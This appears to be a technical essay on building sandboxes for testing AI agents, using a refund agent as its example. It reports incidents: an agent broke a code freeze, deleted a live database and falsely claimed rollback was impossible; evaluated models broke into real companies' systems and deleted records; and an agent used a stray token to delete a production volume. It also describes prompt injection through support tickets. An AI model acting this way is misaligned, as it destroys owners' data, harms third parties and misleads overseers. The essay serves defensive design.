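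- Harmlessness: no call that the sandbox accepts touches real money, people or records.
- Fidelity: N_sandbox(c₁, …, cₙ) = N_production(c₁, …, cₙ), for every sequence of calls that matters to the test.

The second condition is about sequences because the answer to a refund request depends on what came before it. The program stripe-mock may meet this condition for a single request but fail it as soon as the agent sends a second request that depends on the first. The condition compares sets of states because there may be several possible outcomes. A refund may succeed or fail, for example. The sandbox must allow the same outcomes as production, but they don't have to occur at the same rates.

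It is easy to make a sandbox either harmless or realistic, but hard to make it both, because many of the things that make production realistic can also hurt people. For example, production sends receipts to real customers, and its identity checks need real people's documents. Leaving these out makes the sandbox safer, but then the shop can't see how the agent handles them.

Sometimes better design avoids the trade-off. For example, PayPal's private inbox for test receipts let developers check the emails without bothering anybody. Test cards similarly let developers test disputes without involving a bank or customer.

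Harmlessness is also easier to verify than fidelity, because a developer can trace where each call goes and which credential it carries. The developer could fully verify fidelity only by sending the same calls to production, which the sandbox is meant to avoid. A shop can partly check fidelity by replaying its past payments in the sandbox and comparing the results with the originals. This covers only sequences of steps that have already happened, and an agent may well try new ones.

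### Documented gaps in Stripe's sandboxes

Stripe's older test environment, now called the legacy test mode sandbox, is the clearest example of a sandbox that can cause harm. It simulates payments but shares some settings with live mode, so a developer who changes a setting during a test might also change it for real customers. Many pages of Stripe's Dashboard, the website where a shop manages its account, show a notice and disable the shared settings. Where there is no notice, Stripe tells developers to assume that a change affects live mode unless they see a test-data banner. An agent operating the Dashboard through a browser may be less likely than a person to check for that banner.

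Stripe's newer sandboxes avoid this. Each one copies the live settings when the developer creates it and keeps its own from then on. An account can have up to five, and an administrator can invite someone to a sandbox without giving them access to live mode. Stripe recommends them for all new work, and a shop testing an agent has little reason to use anything else unless it needs a feature that only the older environment supports.

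Stripe's *Keep test subscriptions lean* explains that the same systems renew subscriptions, create invoices and send events for both test and live records. Abandoned test subscriptions keep renewing and take up capacity that live customers could use. This is a small harm compared with a mistaken refund, but an agent that creates subscriptions in a loop would make it worse.

The other gaps concern fidelity:

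- Identity, Stripe's service for checking who a person is, performs no checks in a sandbox. A shop whose agent verifies customers before large refunds can't use it to find out whether an impostor would get through.
- Stripe does not email customers by default. Paying an invoice in a sandbox, for instance, sends no receipt. Developers can send invoices and receipts by hand from the Dashboard, but an agent that promises the customer an automatic email won't be caught out by the test.
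- A person can cancel a card refund within 30 minutes in a sandbox. In live mode the period is short but unspecified, so a shop should not design its agent's safeguards around the 30 minutes.
- Stripe can't simulate one of its pricing plans, known as IC+, in which the fee varies with the cost of each transaction. For shops on this plan, the fees in a test may be wrong.
- A marketplace can't link its own sandbox to the sandboxes of the businesses that sell through it. An agent that refunds a buyer and recovers the money from a seller needs some other kind of test.

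For the lamp shop, the missing emails and the instant refunds probably matter most. The missing emails affect what the agent can truthfully tell the customer, and the instant refunds affect whether it should say that the refund is complete. The two refund cards largely fix the refund problem, but the shop would have to build its own fix for the missing emails.

### Four ways to build one

A vendor's test environment covers only the vendor's records. The shop has its own as well, such as orders, customer accounts and notes from earlier complaints, and the agent will read and change those too. The main ways to provide safe versions are:

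| Method | What is real | What is fake | How it resets | Remaining privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test environment (Stripe) | Much of the vendor's own software | Money, cards and banks' decisions | Delete the test data or create a new sandbox | Low, unless somebody enters real customers' details |
| Masked copy of production (Salesforce) | Structure of the records and many of their values | The masked values | Copy production again and mask the new copy | Fields or records that the masking missed |
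| Copy-on-write database fork | All the data at the moment of the fork | Nothing at first | Discard the fork and make another | The same as in production, unless the owner masks the data |
| Simulated service (PaperTiger) | Nothing of the vendor's | The whole service | Restart it and load the starting records again | Very low with invented records, higher with recorded traffic |

#### Masked copies

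Invented records tend to be too tidy. Gearset's *In-place Salesforce data masking for secure sandbox testing* argues that they miss the relationships between records and the way different kinds of data behave in real workflows. A shop might invent ten customers with one order each, while its real customers include two people who share an email address and another with a half-finished exchange from last year. An agent that handles the invented customers correctly may fail on the real ones. The argument is sound, though Gearset benefits from it because it sells tools for copying and masking data.

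A copy of production keeps those oddities along with people's private details. Masking changes the private details and leaves the rest. Salesforce offers three levels of masking, which replace a value with random characters, replace it with a similar kind of word, or delete it. Deletion gives the most privacy and needs the least computing, but Salesforce warns that it can make some business processes impossible to test. For example, if the refund agent identifies customers by name and postcode, it can't do so when both fields are empty. Replacing each name with another plausible name would keep that step working.

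Masking software can also leave some data unmasked. According to Gearset's *How to mask data in Salesforce*, Salesforce's tool doesn't support some types of field and can skip records when several masking rules apply to them. Gearset competes with this tool, but its advice to inspect a sample of the masked records is sensible and takes little effort to follow. Free text deserves particular attention because it can contain identifying details. For example, a note saying that a customer's husband has died and she wants to return his birthday present may identify her even if her name is gone.

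#### Database forks

Fully copying a large database takes time and storage. A copy-on-write fork avoids most of both because it starts with no data of its own and reads the same stored blocks as the original. When a test changes a block, the database writes a new version that only the fork uses, leaving the original unchanged. A developer can therefore give every test run its own fork and delete it afterwards.

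The fork starts with every production record, so it has excellent fidelity for questions about the data. Forking alone doesn't protect privacy, because an agent that can send what it reads to an outside address can leak real customers' details as easily from the fork as from production. The fork also covers only the database, so the refund agent would still need a test key for the payment service.

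Replit, whose agent builds and changes web applications, keeps separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's *Production Databases*, the development database holds test data, and the production database holds real users' data, which the agent cannot modify. Before publishing, the user can try the changes in a preview, which is a temporary, isolated copy of production.

The separation has one deliberate exception. When the user publishes the application, Replit applies the agent's changes to the development database's structure to the production database too. If the agent deleted a column that seemed unused in the test data, publishing would delete the same column from production, along with any real data in it. This makes the preview an important step. The preview should also match production more closely than the development database does, because since December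 4, 2025, Replit has run development databases on its own infrastructure and production databases on an outside service called Neon. Replit notes that the two differ in storage limits and in how connections behave.

Replit can also restore a production database to an earlier point in time. That helps after an accident but doesn't make production a sandbox, because the application needs a separate rollback and restoring the database can't recall an email or a payment.

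#### Simulated services

A company can also write its own imitation of the vendor's service. Enaia's *PaperTiger* imitates Stripe for applications written in Elixir. Unlike stripe-mock, it keeps state, so it can simulate billing cycles and event delivery. Enaia built it because using Stripe's real test accounts makes tests depend on an outside company, with network delays, rate limits, and test data that varies between runs.

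These problems are worse with agents than with ordinary software. An agent can respond differently to the same complaint, so the shop may want to run each test hundreds of times. Stripe tells developers not to use its sandboxes for heavy loads, but a simulation on the shop's own machines has no such limit. The simulation can also run inside a compute sandbox with no outside connections.

A simulation contains only the rules its author knew about and remembered to include. If the author didn't know that Stripe permits refunds during an inquiry, the simulation may reject them, and the shop will have an agent that is wrong about real inquiries. Stripe warns that imitations can differ from its service in "nuanced (and potentially dangerous) ways" and tells developers to also test every change in Stripe's own test environment.

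Testing a single refusal can be simpler. Stripe's *Automated testing* suggests producing an error with a test card, copying the error, and returning the copy in later tests. Other tools record a whole exchange with the service and play it back. Recordings work well for software that sends the same requests every time. But an agent may look up the charge before the customer on one run and the customer before the charge on the next, so the recording may not contain a reply to the agent's request.

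A mixture probably makes the most sense for the refund agent. The shop could use a simulation for the many repeated runs, then Stripe's sandbox for the fewer runs used to decide whether the agent is ready. The test orders could come from a masked copy of production data, with some invented ones for rare cases.

### Making the records match

Using the masked copy with the Stripe sandbox creates a problem that neither has alone. Each order in the copy contains the identifier of a real Stripe payment, which doesn't exist in the sandbox because Stripe keeps test and live records apart. If the agent requests a refund with the test key and the real identifier, it gets an error. The shop might conclude that the agent can't issue refunds, when the fault is in the test data.

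To prevent this, the shop has to create a payment for the same amount in the Stripe sandbox for every order it plans to use, and write the new payment's identifier into the masked copy. If an order lists two lamps at $40 each but the test payment was for $50, Stripe will reject a refund for both lamps, which will hide the mistake the test was meant to catch.

The shop also has to reset the orders and payments together. If it restores only the orders, the next run will begin with an order that looks untouched and a payment that the agent has already refunded. Stripe can delete all the test data in a sandbox, but the sandbox is unusable during the deletion, and some information attached to a test card can carry over between tests. It is usually simpler to create a new customer, order and payment for each run, with a different card for any test that depends on the card's history.

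Old records then build up. Stripe recommends removing them at the end of each test, even if the test fails, and labelling each one with the run that created it so that a scheduled job can find any that remain. Because that job deletes and cancels things automatically, Stripe advises giving it a test key, which can't affect live subscriptions.

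## Telling the two apart in hard cases

Because vendors use the word "sandbox" so loosely, a product's name is a poor guide to what it protects. Two questions about the setup are more useful:

1. If the agent runs code that no tool offers, what stops it?
2. If the agent makes a call that it is allowed to make, what changes in the world?

The refund agent has one tool for running short scripts and another for requesting refunds. It has no tool for reading the shop's payment key or sending the order file to a stranger, but a script could try to do either. The shop has a compute sandbox if it can answer the first question by naming something outside the agent that would block the attempt, such as a kernel rule or a virtual machine with no network connection. An instruction in the agent's prompt isn't enough, because a hidden command in a complaint might override it.

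The second question is what the refund tool changes when it works as intended. If a refund changes only a made-up payment, and the service responds as the live one would, the shop has a test-data sandbox. Made-up inputs alone aren't enough, since an agent in HiveMQ's Sandbox Mode receives them and still takes real actions.

The answer to the second question can differ for each service the agent uses. Fruxon's *Sandbox Mode*, part of the documentation for an agent platform, says that one run can mix sandboxed and live tools. According to tianpan.co's *The World Has No Staging Environment* (2026), a blog post about testing agents, Stripe has an excellent sandbox but Gmail has none. A shop that checked only whether its refund tool was sandboxed might therefore email real customers about test refunds.

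### The four combinations

| | Permitted calls change only test records | Permitted calls change real records |
|---|---|---|
| Something outside the agent limits its code | Both sandboxes. The script has a copy of the orders, and refunds go to Stripe's test records. Neither a bad script nor a wrong refund costs the shop anything. | Compute sandbox only. The script can't damage the real order file, but if the agent refunds both lamps, the customer gets $80 instead of $40. |
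| Nothing limits the agent's code | Test-data sandbox only. Refunding both lamps costs nothing, but a bad script can overwrite the real order file or send it to a stranger. | Neither. The shop can lose both its order file and its money. |

A developer who tries out the agent on a laptop with a Stripe test key usually has only the test-data sandbox. This setup can be less safe than it seems. Refunds made with the refund tool are harmless, but if the laptop also has a live payment key in a settings file, a script could find the key and make a real refund without the tool.

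### What a key does on each side

A compute sandbox treats a payment key as a secret to withhold from the agent's code, while a payment service uses the key to select the records that a request can affect. According to Stripe's *API keys*, secret keys for sandboxes begin with `sk_test_` and live ones with `sk_live_`, and a program using one kind can't reach the other kind's records. Stripe is also more careful with live keys, showing a developer a newly created live secret key only once, while sandbox keys can be looked up at any time.

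A test key inside a compute sandbox is a small risk, since a thief could use it only to tamper with made-up payments. The shop should still keep the test key outside the sandbox if it plans to keep the live key outside in production. Otherwise the agent might write scripts that depend on reading the key, which would work in the test but fail after launch.

The key can also affect which controls the agent encounters. Stripe says that under its default rules, a refund request made with an agent-tagged live key returns an `approval_required` error while a person reviews it. If the shop tests with an untagged key and launches with a tagged one, the agent may first see this error in production. It might mistake the error for a failure and try again. Before relying on a sandbox test of its approval rules, the shop should check that those rules work in the sandbox.

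Developers can easily be wrong about which key an agent is using. Stripe warns that viewing a sandbox in the Dashboard doesn't affect a developer's code, because the key determines which environment the code uses. A developer could be looking at test payments while the agent refunds real ones. tianpan.co reports that many agent systems have only one set of credentials per tool, so every test runs on production. The post gives no figures, but one of Fruxon's settings shows how a test can reach production. If a developer runs an agent in `SANDBOX` mode but leaves a service's own sandbox setting at `NONE`, Fruxon uses live credentials for that service by default. The exception is evaluation runs, in which Fruxon reads from production and simulates any changes.

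Stripe can also limit what somebody can do with a live key. Its *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows* recommends that developers try its agent tools in test mode and use restricted keys, which carry only chosen permissions. An access policy can also restrict a key to particular network addresses. Stripe then blocks requests from any other address and notifies the shop. This would stop the script that found a live key on the laptop, unless the test machine and the production server shared an address.

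### Shared and separate hostnames

Stripe's *API Reference* gives a single hostname, `api.stripe.com`, for test and live requests, and the API key determines whether a request is test or live. PayPal's *REST API URLs* lists `api-m.sandbox.paypal.com` for testing and `api-m.paypal.com` for live payments. Plaid, which connects applications to bank accounts, also has separate hostnames for its sandbox and production.

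With PayPal, a compute sandbox's egress rules can allow test requests and block live ones. If the allowlist contains only the test hostname, a script that finds a live PayPal credential can't use it from inside the sandbox. The rule has to give the exact hostname, because a pattern such as `*.paypal.com` would match both the test and live hostnames.

With Stripe, an allowlist of hostnames that permits test refunds also permits live ones, so only the key can separate them. The shop has to keep live keys out of the sandbox. As a second precaution, it can use a proxy that replaces any key in a request with the test key, so that a live key the agent found would not work inside the sandbox.

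A hostname doesn't reveal how a company has built its sandbox. Redocly, which sells tools for documenting web services, distinguishes sandboxes that share production's infrastructure from those with their own servers and databases. In the shared kind, a bug might mix test data into production reports, while the separate kind might fall behind the live version. Redocly gives Stripe as an example of separate infrastructure, but its only evidence is that test records aren't accessible in live mode. Stripe's own documentation describes the same systems renewing test and live subscriptions.

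### Seven borderline cases

| Setup | What stops unexpected code? | What does a permitted call change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging environment | Depends on its access rules | Depends on its keys and databases | Both, either or neither |
| Mock function | Nothing | Nothing | Neither, unless it keeps records and applies the service's rules |
| Dry run | Nothing | Usually nothing | Neither: it checks one request at a time |
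| Read-only access to production | Nothing | No production records, but real data can leak | Neither: it limits the agent's permissions |
| Forked database inside a virtual machine | The virtual machine, if its network rules are strict | Only the fork | Both, but only for the database |
| Browser logged in to a test account | Nothing that limits the agent's own code | Test records, if the login can't reach live ones | Test-data sandbox, with that condition |
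| Tool responses written by another model | Nothing | Nothing | Neither, unless other software keeps the records and applies the rules |

#### Dry runs

A dry run checks an action without carrying it out. In the simplest version, a developer adds a `dry_run` option to a tool so the tool logs the agent's request instead of sending it. tianpan.co calls this "mostly theater". The log doesn't show how the service would have replied, and the agent plans its next step around a made-up "ok".

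A dry run on the service's side is more informative, though services differ in how much they check. One version from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, checks only whether the caller has permission. Kubernetes runs all its usual checks and returns the record it would have stored, without storing it. If the real request would trigger an add-on with side effects, Kubernetes rejects the dry run.

Even this version can't test a series of actions. Suppose a payment service offered a dry run like the one in Kubernetes. The agent could request a $40 refund on the $80 payment ten times, and every request would pass, because the service would have no record of the earlier ones.

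Kubernetes also requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real action, so an agent that can rehearse a deletion can perform it by leaving out one parameter. AWS's encryption key management service charges a small fee for dry runs and counts them towards the customer's request quota, so an agent that made thousands of them could slow down production.

#### Read-only access to production

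Supabase, a database host, lets AI models query its customers' databases through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside services. Supabase advises against connecting a model to a production database, but recommends read-only mode for anyone who must. In that mode, the database runs each query as a user who cannot change anything.

An agent can still do harm by reading. Supabase gives the example of a support ticket with a hidden command to copy a sensitive table into the reply. Read-only mode would stop the agent from writing that reply to the database, but the agent might be able to send it another way, such as by email. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* reports no known customer data leak through MCP, but it ranks prompt injection as the main concern, even in read-only mode.

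Read-only access also can't show what happens when the agent issues a refund. Fruxon has a hybrid setting that reads from production and sends changes to a simulator. This prevents real refunds, but production has no record of the simulated ones. After a simulated refund, the agent might look up the payment, see no refund, and request another. The hybrid suits agents that mostly read, and Fruxon recommends it for them.

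#### A forked database inside a virtual machine

This is the best protected of the seven setups. The virtual machine confines the agent's code, and the agent's changes to the database stay in the fork.

The fork contains customers' details and may also contain live credentials if the shop stores any in its database, so the virtual machine needs strict rules on outbound network traffic.

A fork of production can be a better test than a development database when the database enforces some of the shop's rules. Replit notes that publishing an application does not copy triggers, small programs that a database runs when a record changes. Suppose the shop's development database has a trigger that rejects any refund larger than the price of the missing item. In a test there, the trigger would block the agent's attempt to refund both lamps. If nobody had added the trigger to production, the same refund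 would go through, and a test on a fork of production would have revealed the problem.

#### A browser logged in to a test account

The verdict depends on what else the agent can reach with its login. PayPal has a separate test website where the agent can log in as a fictitious buyer or seller, and the shop can block the live site. Stripe's page for managing keys, however, has a switch from sandbox to live mode, so an agent logged in as the shop's owner could reach the live keys with one click. The shop can prevent this by giving the agent a login that works only in the sandbox.

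For services without a sandbox, such as Gmail, tianpan.co suggests using a real account that the developer owns and filling it with realistic invented messages. This is a reasonable substitute, but the account sends real emails, so it is harmless only if the developer also owns every address it sends them to.

A web browser has its own sandbox, which confines the code on web pages but doesn't restrict what the agent clicks. If the browser is also logged in to the shop's real email, the agent can use that too.

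#### Responses written by another model

A developer can use a second language model to simulate the payment service. This is quick to set up and moves no money, but the model has to keep track of the records, and it might reject an excessive refund on one run and approve it on the next. The simulator and the agent might also make the same mistake about Stripe's rules, especially if they are copies of the same model, and the agent's error would then look correct in the test.

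It is safer to have ordinary software keep the records and apply the rules. Fruxon's simulator keeps records of what the agent creates, imitates the format of each vendor's identifiers, and checks that references point to existing records. But it builds its results from general categories such as "create" and "update", so a shop shouldn't assume that it follows Stripe's rules on disputes.

A model is better suited to playing the customer, because a customer can complain about a missing lamp in many valid ways. An evaluator can still score the result from the shop's records. According to tianpan.co, τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, simulates both the customer and the database, then compares the final database with the correct one.

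### Do mocks and staging environments count?

Some vendors say that mocks and staging environments are not sandboxes. *Agent Sandboxes*, a guide Botha wrote for Fly.io, excludes both. Fly.io sells microVMs for running agents. Botha defines a sandbox as an environment where an agent can make real decisions and take real actions without real consequences, and argues that agents tested only with mocks often behave differently when they encounter real responses and delays. The guide gives no data for this, but it is plausible. Redocly also excludes both, but on the grounds that a mock usually keeps no records and that a staging environment is for a company's own staff, while a sandbox is for outside customers.

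The argument about mocks is right for stripe-mock but weaker for a simulation that keeps records, like PaperTiger. Botha's definition also allows a sandbox to simulate tool responses, which is what a mock does. PayPal's sandbox combines the two, since according to PayPal, a developer can add a header to a request to force a chosen error, such as a duplicate invoice number. *Sandbox Mock vs Production. Differences*, from the telecoms company Telefónica, describes a "Sandbox Mock" that returns fake or predefined responses.

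The case against staging environments is less convincing. Redocly's objection is about who uses the environment, which doesn't affect whether a refund made there is real. Redocly also says that a separately built sandbox is often a mirror of staging that outsiders can use, and Stripe suggests creating a sandbox for staging. The eCQI Resource Center's *Sandbox*, a US government definition for health software, describes an isolated, controlled environment with, for some applications, enough realistic data to imitate the clinical system. A staging environment with its own database and test keys could meet that description.

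A better objection for Botha would be that shared test environments change over time. This is a good reason to reset a staging environment before each test, but a company can do that and still call it a staging environment.

Much of the dispute arises because "sandbox" has two meanings. Redocly uses it to mean a service that outside developers can send requests to, so its main concern is whether the service keeps data from earlier requests. Botha means a place to run an agent, so containing the agent matters more. A shop that followed only Redocly's advice might leave the agent's scripts unconfined, and one that followed only Botha's might have no realistic payments to test.

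Botha warns that isolation alone is insufficient and separates where an agent runs from what it can reach, but both points concern the first diagnostic question. Fly.io's own product also needs additions to meet Botha's definition. Its microVMs start with unrestricted outbound network access, so a refund agent with a live Stripe key could pay out real money from inside one. Replacing the live key with a test key would prevent this, but restricting the network to `api.stripe.com` would not.

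## Why neither kind can replace the other

With only a compute sandbox, the lamp shop can still lose money, and with only a test-data sandbox, it can still lose its order file. Both gaps follow from a short argument with two premises:

1. A compute sandbox controls where a request can go, but it doesn't check whether the owner wants the change that the request makes.
2. A test-data sandbox makes a request harmless only if the request goes to that sandbox.

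An agent that both runs code and changes records can therefore do real damage if either sandbox is missing.

Let A be the set of everything the agent could do with its code and tools, and let H be the set of everything it could do without affecting real money, people or records. A test is safe if A ⊆ H, meaning that everything the agent can do is harmless. Compute sandboxes mostly make A smaller, while test-data sandboxes make H larger by giving permitted calls a harmless destination.

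With only a compute sandbox and a live payment key, the shop's agent can issue a real refund for two lamps. The shop could prevent this only by blocking Stripe, which the agent needs. With only a test-data sandbox, refunds made with the refund tool are harmless, but the agent can still do whatever a script can do on the machine, such as emailing the order file to a stranger. To make all of those actions harmless, the shop would need a harmless copy of every file and service the machine can reach, which isn't possible if the machine has an open internet connection.

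The premise about compute sandboxes is easier to dispute, because a proxy can inspect more than a request's destination. For example, the shop's proxy could reject any refund above $40. This would stop the agent from refunding both lamps, but also block the correct $80 refund for a customer who received neither lamp. To tell the two cases apart, the proxy would need records of what the customer ordered, what arrived and what the shop had already refunded. A rule that uses all of this is the shop's refund policy, and the shop would still need to test it on harmless records.

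Not every agent needs both kinds of sandbox. A compute sandbox with no network connection is enough for testing an agent that only tidies files, because the agent has no outside records to change. An agent that never runs code and only calls one or two fixed tools mainly needs test data. Delta's assistant may have been this kind of agent, if the travel blog's guess about the cancelled ticket is right. Coding agents usually both run code and act on outside records, and three incidents with them show what happens when one safeguard is missing.

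### Replit: live records in a development workspace

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted the app's live database. He had told it to change nothing without his permission. According to Fortune, the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

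Heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation that it ran `npm run db:push` because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. A command with that name typically updates a database's structure to match the app's code. An agent's account of its motives is weak evidence, and this agent had already given Lemkin false reports about how well the app was working. The evidence for the technical failure is better. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. Heise explains that Replit was using the same database for preview, testing and production.

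A stricter compute sandbox would not have helped much. The app stored its records in that database, so the agent needed a connection to it in order to build and test the app. A network rule that allowed the connection would have allowed the deletion too, because development and the live app used the same records. Replit could have blocked the connection, but then the agent couldn't have done its job.

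Blocking the command by name would also have been a poor solution, since developers routinely run commands like this on disposable databases. The command was dangerous because of the records in the database it connected to, and the machine running it had no means of identifying them.

The freeze didn't protect the records either, because it was only an instruction to the agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. He tried again on July 20 and says the agent broke the new freeze within seconds.

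Lemkin got his data back. The agent had told him that a rollback was impossible, but on July 19 he reported that it had worked. According to Heise, he also said that the app was a demo, although the deleted data was real, and put his loss at about 100 hours of work. The incident was therefore less destructive than the headlines suggested, but Lemkin might have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent.

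Replit's main response was to separate the development and production databases. Masad said this would prevent such a deletion "categorically", and the change was in beta testing when Heise wrote about it. Replit says the separation now applies to every app. The app's code finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has one value in the workspace and another in the published app. If an agent ran the same command in the workspace today, it would normally damage only the development database. The agent can view production data through a read-only copy.

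The new arrangement gives the agent's code harmless records to work on, as a test-data sandbox does, but doesn't limit the code any more than the old arrangement did. Replit has also added some protection for the production database. When a user publishes an update, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval before applying them. If a user removes a whole production database, Replit's support staff can recover it within seven days.

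"Categorically" was still too strong. Replit warns in its documentation that an app may use a database the user has connected separately, which Replit's separation doesn't cover. Also, when a user copied an app on Replit's previous database system, the copy kept the original's database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same records. Replit didn't shut down these shared databases until June 8, 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

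### Anthropic: fictional targets and an open network

Replit's agent had live records instead of the test records it needed. Anthropic ran a set of cybersecurity tests in 2026 that used fictional targets but a real network.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find secret information called the flag. The machine belongs to a made-up company, so breaking into it harms nobody. It serves the same purpose as a test-data sandbox, although it isn't a test version of a business service.

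Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on tests in which models had internet access even though the prompts described the environment as a simulation without it. This happened because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. In six of them, across three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

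In one incident, the made-up company's name matched the domain of an active website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company's machine in four runs, found the real company online, and broke into its systems. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

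The company, the scenario and the flag were invented, but this made no difference once a request went to somebody else's server. A test's designer can give a fictional company an address ending in `.test`, which internet standards reserve for testing, so no real company can have it. This would have prevented the coincidence in one incident, but it would not have removed the internet connection that all the incidents depended on. In another incident, software that a model put online ran on 15 outside systems, including one that belonged to a security company with no connection to the exercise.

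None of the models had to break through a barrier to get online. In a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Axios says that the environment had been left connected and that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape".

#### The incident that the first review missed

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In the first review, the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The total is now four incidents and seven runs, all in tests built by the same partner.

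Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring, particularly because the wider search found the incident that the earlier search had missed, but it still depended on a model to recognise the problem.

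Reading a sample of transcripts is also a poor way to discover an open network. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including even one of the six. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

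Testing the network directly would be much more efficient. Before a run, an evaluator can try to contact an outside address from inside the environment. Anthropic lists careful checks of this kind among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. But the evaluator would have to check every machine in the exercise. In the incident that affected 15 outside systems, the model got online with credentials it found during the exercise, so an evaluator who checked only its starting machine might have found nothing wrong.

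### PocketOS: a staging task and a production volume

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the database in nine seconds.

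The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers reconstruct the rest from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is plausible, but the model wrote it afterwards and it may not describe what caused the deletion. If it is right, the agent relied on the word "staging" much as a hurried developer might. The label had no effect on a request sent to Railway's general API with a token that also worked on production.

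#### Would a compute sandbox have stopped it?

A compute sandbox might have stopped the deletion, depending on where the token was. Crane says only that the token was in a file unrelated to the task. Heise's *AI agent deletes data*, which relies on Crane's post, places it elsewhere in the company's data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it was stored on the user's machine. None of the three accounts specifies whether it was inside the project folder.

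A rule against reading files outside that folder would have kept the agent from reading the token, unless the token was inside the folder. NVIDIA's red team recommends such a rule but doesn't include it among its three required controls. What happened at PocketOS is a good argument for requiring it.

The network rules would then have been the only remaining barrier. Blocking Railway completely would have worked, but an agent that manages a staging environment on Railway may well need access to it. An allowlist of hostnames would not have separated a safe deletion from a disastrous one, because only an identifier in the body of the request showed which volume the agent was deleting. A proxy would have needed a list of PocketOS's production volumes to catch the mistake.

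#### Two accounts of the same deletion

Crane and Railway agree on the basic events but disagree on several points that affect who should have prevented them:

| Question | Crane, the day after the deletion | Abdelwahab, for Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Anything, because Railway's tokens have no scoping | Anything in the account, because it had the widest of four levels of access |
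| What stood between the request and the deletion? | Nothing | Nothing in the API, though the dashboard had a 48-hour delay |
| What happened to the backups? | They were in the same volume, so Railway deleted them too | They looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters |
| Could Railway recover the data? | No answer after more than 30 hours | Yes, all of it |

Timing explains the last disagreement. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data. His criticism was still fair when he made it, because a company without its booking records on a Saturday morning can't plan around a recovery its host hasn't promised.

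According to Abdelwahab, a Railway account token gives access to everything in the account, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project or a single environment within it. A fourth kind, for outside applications, carries only the permissions the user grants. So Crane was wrong to say that Railway had no narrower tokens. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice clear, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

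Part of Crane's complaint still holds after this correction. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he wanted tokens that allow some operations and forbid others. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention any way to limit what they can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume. But if Crane needed to manage production domains, even the narrowest token available, one limited to production, could presumably have deleted the production database.

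#### The 48-hour delay

Railway knew before the PocketOS incident that deletions through its API were immediate. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes how a customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call on April 13, eleven days before the incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. The customer didn't mention an AI agent and seems to have made an ordinary human mistake.

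After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. This is a good safeguard because it also works in production, where a test-data sandbox can't help. The delay gives the owner time to cancel a wrong deletion, though it doesn't stop an agent from requesting one.

A delay on deletions helps only if the owner notices in time. Crane did, and contacted two people at Railway within ten minutes. But two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into had noticed nothing when Anthropic told them, about three months after the earliest of those break-ins. The delay also doesn't help if the agent has overwritten records or sent them to somebody else.

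Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which offers them a fixed set of tools. According to the post, with this server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". Using the server is sensible because it avoids storing long-lived tokens on the user's machine, but the claim is too strong. An agent can still use a permitted tool to make a change that nobody wants. And the agent at PocketOS didn't use a tool designed for it. If a powerful token remains in a file that the agent can read, the agent can still use that token instead of the server.

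### Were these only misconfigurations?

A sceptic could say that each incident had a simple cause and fix. Replit should have used two databases, Irregular's test environment should have been offline, and PocketOS should have used a narrower token. On this view, the incidents are a reason to configure systems properly, but they don't show that anyone needs two kinds of sandbox.

The sceptic is right that the immediate causes were configuration failures. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But the correct setup in that case was a closed network around fictional targets, which combines a compute sandbox with harmless test targets. At Replit, the correct setup was a separate development database, which is the test-data sandbox that had been missing. In each case, proper configuration meant having both kinds of sandbox.

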